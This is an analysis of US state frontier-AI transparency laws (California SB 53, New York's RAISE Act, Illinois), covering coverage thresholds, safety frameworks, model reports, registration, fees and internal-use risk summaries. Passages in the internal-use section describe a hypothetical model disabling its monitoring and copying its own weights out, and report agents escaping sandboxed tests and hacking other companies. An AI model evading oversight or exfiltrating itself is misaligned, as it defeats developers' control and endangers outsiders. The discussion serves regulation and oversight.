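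One of their arguments is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which improves its answers by reasoning for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Basing the threshold directly on dangerous abilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

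Their other main argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method from a careless lab, or a malicious employee might sabotage the lab's safety systems. A lab might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as one that can carry out complex tasks on its own but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows about them. Rules about individual models would miss these risks, but rules about how the company runs itself could address them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to finance, where American law regulates many institutions as a whole because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, change slowly enough that regulators can approve them one at a time.

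Regulating the company would also avoid disputes about when a model is new. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new one must say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that each company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its systems, and also before major decisions that carry serious risk.

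Compute thresholds have the practical advantages described earlier. They also spare small developers automatically, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier* from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that while developers relied on ever larger training runs, regulators could follow progress by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model could do. These advantages shrink as more of a model's ability comes from sources other than larger training runs, the trend Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

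A more direct objection is that companies could evade the test by splitting their research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot among so few companies. The affiliate rule in the state acts is a simple version of the same remedy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. If a modest firm could train a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would not cover that firm. They admit that they have no very good solution to this. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, and they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. How well a spending test works therefore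 depends largely on how long the most dangerous abilities remain with a few rich companies.

The state acts combine the two approaches by making the heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger that combines compute with spending instead of revenue could be a sensible intermediate step. Several duties already concern the company as a whole, including the parts of the framework on internal governance, cybersecurity and internal use. But the transparency report still depends on identifying a new or substantially modified model, and the acts leave each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as one.

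A spending test would cover the start-up in the table, which spends $2 billion, twice the threshold in the sample statute. But it would probably exempt the software company, whose one training run cost $167 million. Spending is also easier to dispute than revenue, because a company can often choose whether to classify an engineer's salary or a batch of chips as research or as a cost of serving customers. If its total were close to $1 billion, it would have a strong reason to choose the classification that kept it below the threshold.

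### Universities and other exemptions

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions with a shared computing centre, without limiting the exemption to research. If a university in Manhattan trained a frontier model for a published study, it would have no duties under the act. If it then licensed the model to a drug company, the licensing would probably fall outside the exemption.

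The original RAISE bill stated only that universities were not large developers, but it did not limit this to universities in New York. The current exemption removes every duty, including incident reporting, but a New Jersey university that ran its model in New York could not use it.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities. A private university with a teaching hospital can easily have gross revenues above $500 million, so it would be a large frontier developer in California if it trained a frontier model. Few universities are likely to do so soon, because training one would cost about $139 million at the prices used here.

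California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

The rewritten RAISE Act also dropped the original bill's rule that a buyer of all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The current definitions of a frontier developer in California and New York depend on who trained the model. A company that buys a finished model, but not the company that made it, could therefore argue that it is not a frontier developer. The seller would remain one, even if it no longer has a copy of the model, because it "has trained" a frontier model.

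### California's yearly review of the definitions

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of the report that preceded SB 53, warned that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. At 3% a year, inflation alone would reduce the $500 million revenue threshold to about $372 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, but SB 53 does not adjust its own.

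SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must recommend whether to change the definitions so that they keep applying to models and developers at the frontier and, for the revenue test, to "well-resourced" developers. It must consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also follow any definition in federal law, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

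The act lists three practical criteria as well, and the revenue test meets them unevenly:

- **Early determination.** A developer should be able to tell before training or release whether the act will apply. A company that begins a four-month run in October and releases the model in February will not know its revenue for the year when it starts.
- **Simplicity.** Most companies can read their total revenue from their accounts. Disputes will mostly concern who controls whom.
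- **Outside verifiability.** Anyone can look up the revenue of a company listed on a stock exchange. Private companies, which include some AI labs, usually do not publish theirs.

A spending test would make it easier to determine early whether a developer counts as large, because developers set their training budgets in advance, but spending would be harder to verify than revenue. The word "well-resourced" also gives the department a reason to recommend covering companies like the start-up, perhaps by applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold.

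The department can only advise, so changing the definition of a covered developer now requires a new law. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change it by regulation, but the amendments that raised the revenue threshold replaced that power with the yearly report. By comparison, the European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself, as the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, points out. The center wants Congress to have a federal body write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

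On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026 and announced information sessions on how to submit them. The department had not filed its first report by August 2026, according to California's register of mandated reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but the deadline was still more than four months away.

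New York's new office must also recommend any updates to the state's act, starting with a report due on 1 January 2028. If California lowered its revenue threshold to $300 million in 2027 and New York kept its current one, a lab with $400 million in revenue would need a framework in California but not in New York. The lab would probably publish the framework on its website, where readers in both states could see it, but only California could penalise the lab for not following it.

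## Publishing a safety framework and a report for each model

A large frontier developer's framework covers all its frontier models, and each transparency report covers one. The framework matters more because the developer must "implement" and "comply with" it. But the acts specify only the topics it must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each.

### The ten matters in a framework

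All three acts list the same ten matters. The table sorts them into four groups.

| Purpose | What the framework must describe |
|---|---|
| Finding dangers | Thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk; the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards; risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight |
| Acting on the findings | Safeguards, called "mitigations"; the review of assessments and safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively itself |
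| Security and emergencies | Protection of unreleased model weights from theft or tampering; how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Keeping the framework working | The use of national, international and industry standards; when and how the developer updates the framework, including how it decides that a model is substantially modified; internal governance |

An adequate answer on thresholds would name the ability that worries the developer, the test for it, the score that crosses the threshold and what the developer will then do. For instance, a developer could promise to set biology tasks for 100 people without specialist training, half using the model and half using only a search engine. If the group with the model completed twice as many tasks, the developer would delay release until outside testers had tried and failed to defeat the model's safeguards.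 An answer such as "We compare each model's abilities with thresholds appropriate to the risk" would be empty, because nobody could show that the developer had broken that promise.

The AI company xAI once set numerical safety limits that outsiders could test. In a review of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded two such limits in xAI's framework. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The second limit was lenient, but according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that exceeded it, scoring 71.9%, a week after publishing the limit in August 2025. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu (2026), in *Silent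 Revision*, a study of how safety frameworks change, found that xAI had dropped the numerical limit on dishonesty by June 2026. In the new text, xAI says it "applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk".

An adequate answer on third parties would commit the developer to using them and set out the terms. For example, the developer might promise to give an outside evaluator three weeks before release with every model above a certain threshold, including a version without safeguards, and to publish the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is much weaker on this point. It lists several kinds of outside help, such as independent evaluations and stress tests of safeguards, but says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would allow the company to consult no one.

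### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten matters. The New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

The words "in detail" set a minimum, although the act does not specify how much detail is enough. The change of verb may also matter, because a company can describe its approach to something it has never done, while a description of how it handles something is a claim about its practice that evidence could prove false. In California, OpenAI could argue that its approach is to consult outside experts when it sees fit. New York could reply that this does not explain when OpenAI consults them, how it chooses them or what it does with their advice.

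California's wording still sets some minimum, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A sentence that only leaves a choice open to the company is arguably not a protocol. Most companies will probably publish one document for all three states, so New York's wording may lead to more detailed frameworks everywhere from January 2027. But each added detail is another commitment the state can penalise a company for breaking, so the company's lawyers have a reason to cut it.

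### The yearly review and the 30-day rule

A developer must review its framework every year but has to update it only "as appropriate". It may decide that nothing needs to change, and it does not have to publish the result of the review.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a change and its justification applies only to a "material modification". The acts do not define "material" or specify how detailed the justification must be. They let a developer weaken its framework and do not require state approval for changes.

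The 30-day deadline can leave the public with an outdated framework. Suppose a framework bars its developer from releasing any model that fails a certain test. The developer drops the rule on 1 March, releases a model that failed the test on 5 March, and publishes the new framework with a justification on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but until then the public could read only the old rule. The state could argue that the old rule still applied on 5 March, because the act requires a developer to follow the same framework it publishes. A cautious developer would publish the change before relying on it.

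A legal minimum can also become the normal practice. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. Zhu found that in February 2026 Microsoft changed this to at least every twelve months, describing the change as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations".

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Providing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, and the Illinois General Assembly added research to that exception. A company that uses a model only internally therefore does not have to publish a report on it, although it may have to give the state a confidential internal-use summary.

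Every frontier developer must include seven items in each model's report: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. The start-up in the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue, could meet this duty in one short paragraph that doesn't mention danger.

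A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A report can therefore be only as informative as the framework behind it. If the framework requires a single test of a model's knowledge of biology, the developer can summarise only that test. If no outsider took part, it can say so.

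Developers may put this information in a larger document, such as the system card that many already publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Illinois also requires the four summaries in a "machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This presumably means a format that software can process, such as a data file with a separate field for each test, score and date. The act does not prescribe a template, so two companies could both comply with files that are hard to compare.

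The acts do not expressly require a developer to update a model's report after release unless it deploys a substantially modified version of the model. The EU's rules are stricter. In its framework, OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It also commits to revising a report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if new evidence materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

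### When a model is substantially modified

The acts leave each large developer to define what counts as a substantial modification in its framework. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so they do not have to state a definition.

Correcting a few wrong answers about public holidays is not a substantial change, and a month of further training that doubles a model's score on hacking tests surely is. It is harder to classify a change that leaves the weights alone but lets the model reason for ten times as long before it answers. The developer could say that this is the same model with a different setting. The state could reply that the law is about catastrophic risk, and that users now have access to a more dangerous version.

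A dispute over Google's Gemini models in February 2026 shows why this question matters. On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher was writing, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations.

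A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it. The group inferred this from the timing and the scores, which are not conclusive because outsiders can measure a jump in performance without seeing which weights produced it.

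OpenAI's framework gives examples of changes that might lead the company to update a report under the EU's rules, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do. It does not give a separate test for when California requires a new report.

### Redactions

A frontier developer may black out parts of the documents it publishes if this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

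Suppose a developer's report describes how testers got a model to explain part of a dangerous laboratory method. The developer could remove the testers' prompts, note that the missing passage describes a way around its safeguards, and keep the original until 2032 if it publishes the report in 2027. It could not properly remove the test result just because it was embarrassing. But no outsider routinely sees the unredacted text in California and New York, whereas Illinois will give auditors access to it.

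These rules apply only to information that the developer wrote down and then removed. A company that leaves a subject vague from the start has nothing to redact, so it does not have to explain what is missing. The five-year rule also does not cover old versions of a framework, which a developer may take off its website when it publishes a new one.

### False and misleading statements

The acts bar every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule is limited to the documents the acts require, so both could apply to a blog post or an interview.

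There is an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon:

- If careful tests supported the claim and researchers later discover a flaw in them, the exception probably applies.
- If the chief executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run any tests, the statement was in good faith but probably not reasonable.
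- If the company had already seen test results that contradicted the claim, the exception does not apply.

The exception does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. If an employee misreads the schedule and the company skips a test that its framework requires, the company has still failed to comply, even if the mistake was honest.

The ban also covers some statements about voluntary policies. A developer can break a promise made outside its framework without violating the duty to comply. But if it then claims to have kept that promise, it may have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

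### What developers have published under SB 53

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the act took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026.

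Both companies also kept their older safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer documents are the companies' frameworks under SB 53, and the older policies go beyond the law in places.

OpenAI's framework is fairly specific about some dangers, such as chemical and biological threats, for which it sets out three tiers of ability. A model reaches the second tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI decides whether a model may have reached a tier partly by comparing its test scores with thresholds set in advance, but the framework does not give those thresholds. The framework is less definite about loss of control, and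 describes most of the tiers for that danger as "exploratory".

Independent reviewers had found similar weaknesses in the voluntary frameworks that came before the law. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unfamiliar risks, and plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but does not require them to use numbers instead of words.

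The first public dispute about compliance arose in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its new framework. OpenAI said in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution and "activating the associated safeguards". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework then required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

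OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

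The dispute shows how a company can benefit from ambiguity in its own framework. If a court found both readings plausible, OpenAI could argue that it had complied under one of them and that its public statements were reasonable. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale use inside the company. By then OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone would be harder to penalise than in February. The state could still point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details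 of its governance.

### Whether readers can see what changed

The 30-day rule is based on the assumption that the public can follow a framework's revisions. Zhu tested this by tracing individual commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the developer, in explaining the revision, told readers that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

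Developers had published an explanation for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these clearly. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type without giving the direction or substance of the change, and they did not mention the remaining 118 at all. The share that readers could not properly identify was therefore:

(134 + 118) / 392 ≈ 64%

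If a vague mention is enough, the share falls to 118 / 392, or about 30%.

Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of improvements. This second finding is less certain, because the gap almost disappears if vague mentions count as announcements.

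Language models did the first pass of the coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. When two other models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu about which changes were announced fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. But their totals were close to Zhu's, so the overall results seem more reliable than the classification of any one change.

Zhu also found that 60% of revisions made before SB 53 took effect lacked a clear announcement, compared with 67% of those made after. This is weak evidence of whether the law works, because there were only eight revisions and some concerned voluntary policies that the 30-day rule does not cover.

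The results for xAI are more relevant to the duty to justify changes. Zhu found 44 material changes between xAI's documents of December 2025 and June 2026, and no explanation for them. If the document is xAI's framework under SB 53, and the changes together amounted to a material modification, the act required xAI to publish a justification by the end of July.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

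In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped a well-known promise from version 2.2 to "pause training" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, until that security was in place. In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy did not change Anthropic's framework under SB 53. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) states that the Frontier Compliance Framework serves as that framework and that the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The 30-day rule therefore did not apply to the rewrite, and breaking the old pause promise would not by itself have violated the act.

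If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It published both anyway, and explained at length why it had loosened its commitments. The state could have sought a penalty if Anthropic had kept training in breach of the promise while it was in force, but the act would not have stopped Anthropic from removing the promise first.

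The explanation was also incomplete. Zhu found 86 material changes in the rewrite, and Anthropic clearly announced 28 of them. It did not mention, for example, dropping a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The rewrite added 26 commitments and changed 60 existing ones, of which 56 were weakened, removed or relocated. The later policy provides for published risk reports, which Anthropic aims to submit to outside review.

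Anthropic has also revised its legal framework. The changelog records new risk tiers on 2 March 2026, changes to two thresholds on 8 June, and a further change to one of them on 24 July. Anthropic made the July change to match an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to a voluntary policy led to a change in the one that the state can enforce. Each entry gives a brief reason, which may be all that the act requires. But Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents, so readers could not check whether the new thresholds were stricter or looser.

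Gallagher thinks the legal framework was weak from the start. She says it is much thinner than the voluntary policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, she argues, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher is a critic, but companies do have an incentive to promise less, because they can be penalised for breaking a promise in their framework but not for leaving it out.

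Some commitments in Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy became less detailed when they moved into its Frontier Compliance Framework. The old policy set out plans for security audits that would sample individual controls and use well-known expert testers. The new framework states that Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California can now enforce that statement, but a breach would be harder to prove than with the earlier, more detailed plans.

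### The case for letting developers write the standard

The main argument for this design is that nobody yet knows what the right standards are. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, has argued that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices, and that technologists should take the lead. Anthropic similarly says in its rewritten policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. A statute that fixed those details in 2025 might have forced companies to run outdated tests in 2027.

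Publication also has some value when the promises are weak. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check them. But it argues that published frameworks create a written record, which regulators can use if the developer's claims later prove false or incomplete. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports this, because the Midas Project could make its accusation only by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published system card.

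When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it publicly rewrote a policy that the law did not cover. Publicity can discourage a company from weakening its promises if customers, employees or investors object. It works less well when competitors are weakening theirs too. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited the speed of its competitors as a reason for dropping the pause.

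Letting developers write their own frameworks can also be defended on political grounds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of frontier AI laws, found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The realistic alternative to self-written frameworks in 2025 may have been no legal duty.

Critics reply that someone other than the companies could write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that public companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed that, for AI, the government set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to work out the technical methods. No such body exists yet, and setting one up would take new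 legislation.

Zhu proposes a smaller change that would let developers set their own standards but require them to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the commitment became stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not of version 3.0. New York's new office might be able to require such a list through its rulemaking power, without new legislation.

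## Filing registrations and internal-use risk summaries with the state

Large frontier developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and they must also send some documents directly to the state. In New York and Illinois, they register by filing a disclosure statement that identifies them and their owners. All three states also require confidential summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, including unreleased ones.

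### What a disclosure statement contains

The two registration laws require almost the same information. Under the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, a statement must give:

- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office it has in the state;
- its main owners;
- a first, second and third contact for questions from the government.

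A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately benefits from the shares, even if they are held in someone else's name. A company listed on a stock exchange must list only owners of 50% or more.

Suppose a founder owns 12% of a private lab, two investment funds own 30% and 6%, and an early employee owns 2%. A third fund sold an 8% stake in 2024. The lab's first statement would name the founder and all three funds, but not the employee. If the lab then listed on a stock exchange and nobody held a majority of its shares, its next statement would name no owners.

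The rule is less clear for a private lab mostly owned by a listed company. The 5% rule applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the 50% rule applies if the parent is listed. A private lab owned 90% by a listed parent and 10% by a foreign fund seems to meet both conditions, but the fund would appear only on the 5% list.

The developer does not have to name its models, give their training compute or describe its safeguards. However, each agency can require more information on its form, so either could ask for a list of models.

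A developer must renew its filing every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. It must also refile if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. A funding round that brings in a new 5% owner probably counts as a material change, so a fast-growing private lab might have to refile several times a year.

Both agencies must publish lists of filers, so outsiders will be able to see which companies consider themselves large frontier developers and ask why a particular company is missing. California has no such list because it does not require registration. The ownership details may also become public, because the confidentiality clauses in the two acts cover incident reports and internal-use summaries but do not mention disclosure statements. A journalist could request a statement under public-records law, although the company might argue that parts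 of it are trade secrets.

### Registration compared with a licence

A large frontier developer needs a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, so it must presumably register before training a model, even one it never releases.

To register, a developer only has to file an accurate form and pay its share of the agency's costs, whether or not its model passed safety tests. A licensing body, by contrast, would normally examine an applicant and could refuse or revoke permission.

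Payment is also a condition, so a developer that files on time but does not pay its bill is operating unlawfully. Neither act expressly lets the agency order the developer to stop operating, although the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

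### Paying for oversight

Both states charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law, in "pro rata" shares. Suppose New York's office costs $10 million a year and there are eight large frontier developers. If they share the cost equally, each pays:

$10 million / 8 = $1.25 million a year

That is 0.25% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for a technology conglomerate.

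However, the New York text does not specify what the "pro rata" shares should be proportional to. If the department used revenue, and the eight companies together took in $1 trillion, a company with revenue of $400 billion would pay $4 million and one with $600 million would pay $6,000. If the department instead counted models, a company with three of the state's 20 frontier models would pay $1.5 million.

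This omission is a little awkward for New York. When Hochul signed the original RAISE bill, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite that followed still leaves a company unable to calculate what it owes. The department could set a formula by regulation, and a company that disliked the formula could challenge it in court.

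Illinois does not define each company's share either, but its act is more specific about the total. The agency estimates its costs for the current year and adds any deficit from earlier years. If it estimated $10 million for both 2027 and 2028 but spent $11 million in 2027, eight companies sharing the total equally would each pay $1.25 million in 2027 and $1.375 million in 2028. A company that first qualified in 2028 would apparently help pay off a deficit from before the act covered it. The act does not provide for returning a surplus, and the fees are nonrefundable unless the agency indicates otherwise.

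Charging developers makes the offices less dependent on the yearly state budget. But because so few companies pay, each one's bill depends heavily on whether the others pay. If two of the eight failed to register and the department divided the cost among the other six, each would pay about $1.67 million until the state recovered the missing shares. Large developers also cover the cost of handling incident reports from smaller frontier developers, which pay nothing in either state.

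### New York's office by December 2026

New York's office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies him as Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. He became deputy director, in charge of implementing the act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that existing Department of Financial Services staff were already working on implementation and that more full-time employees would join over the following weeks and months.

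The department said that DIGIT had opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the online portal opened on 10 November, which gives companies that already qualify about seven weeks to register before the deadline of 1 January 2027.

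The department has also issued guidance that developers must file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late 2026. Guidance is weaker than a regulation, so a company that filed 45 days after the quarter ended could argue that the act requires only a summary every three months and that the department cannot shorten the period without making a formal rule. The guide does not mention any proposed regulations, so the formula for sharing costs was probably still unsettled when it was published.

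DIGIT has the power to make such rules. The act authorises it to adopt regulations to carry out the law and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples include information about what happened after an incident, and sending frameworks to the office as well as publishing them. The clause is in the section on rulemaking, where it would have little purpose if the office could only consider new requirements and not impose them, as a company might argue.

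This power probably has limits. Spangler reports that Hochul said the state could also investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. DIGIT could plausibly require developers to report whether they have one. Requiring them to build one would be harder to justify as a rule about reporting or publication, and might need a new law. The Illinois act has no similar clause for adding reporting duties, although the Illinois agency can ask for more information in the disclosure statement.

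New York has also set up a research centre at the state's Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore cannot examine unreleased models, which are the main subject of the internal-use summaries.

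### Why a model used only inside the company matters

A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, for example to write software or run experiments. During that time, the model might have access to the company's code, its computing systems and the weights of other models. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and plans to release it in September. In the meantime, 500 engineers use it, and it has permission to edit the software that monitors it. If the model disabled the monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server, it could harm people outside the company even though no customer had used it.

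The public transparency report on this model is not due until September. But if in February the company assessed the risk of using the model internally, New York's guidance would require it to send the state a summary by 30 April, more than four months before the public learned of the risk.

None of the acts defines "internal use", and it is unclear whether it includes testing. Spangler mentions several cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, usually with access to software tools) broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A developer could argue that such a risk comes from developing the model rather than using it, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. The state could reply that giving an agent a task and letting it run is a use of the model, whatever the purpose. The state's reading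 fits the acts better, since they expressly require frameworks to cover the risk that an internally used model gets around oversight.

New York's act covers only models with a connection to the state, so a San Francisco company that trained and used an unreleased model entirely in California could leave that model out of its New York summaries. If even a few engineers in a Manhattan office used the model, it would probably count as operating partly in New York.

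### The schedule for internal-use summaries

By default, developers file a summary of internal-use risks every three months. All three states allow another "reasonable" schedule, but they differ in how much control the developer has over it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets another schedule | The developer, by telling the state in writing | The developer asks, and the office must agree | The developer, in writing; unclear whether the agency must agree |
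| Who may see the summaries | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorisation to know | Staff with a specific need to know |
| Open to public-records requests | No | No, but the clause contains an error | No |

If a developer wanted to report once a year, it would only have to inform California. The state would then have to show that a yearly schedule was unreasonable. In New York, the three-month schedule would continue until DIGIT agreed to the change. Illinois allows a schedule that the developer specifies "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The last words could mean that the agency must agree to the schedule, or only to the updates.

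A company that files in all three states would probably prefer to prepare one summary on one schedule. New York's office has the clearest power to refuse a longer interval, so the interval it accepts may also determine how often California and Illinois receive summaries.

### The meaning of "any assessment"

Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The acts do not directly require developers to carry out such an assessment, so a developer that has not done one may have nothing to send.

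The framework largely closes this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the developer must then do what it has promised. How much the state receives depends on the wording of that promise. Consider three companies:

- The first promises to assess every model before more than 50 employees can use it. It does so, and must send the state a summary of each assessment.
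- The second promises to assess internal use "where appropriate". It never finds this appropriate, makes no assessments and sends no summaries. The state would have to argue that the framework was too vague, or that the company could not reasonably have thought an assessment inappropriate.
- The third makes the same promise as the first but skips the assessments. It has no summary to send, but it has broken its framework, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty.

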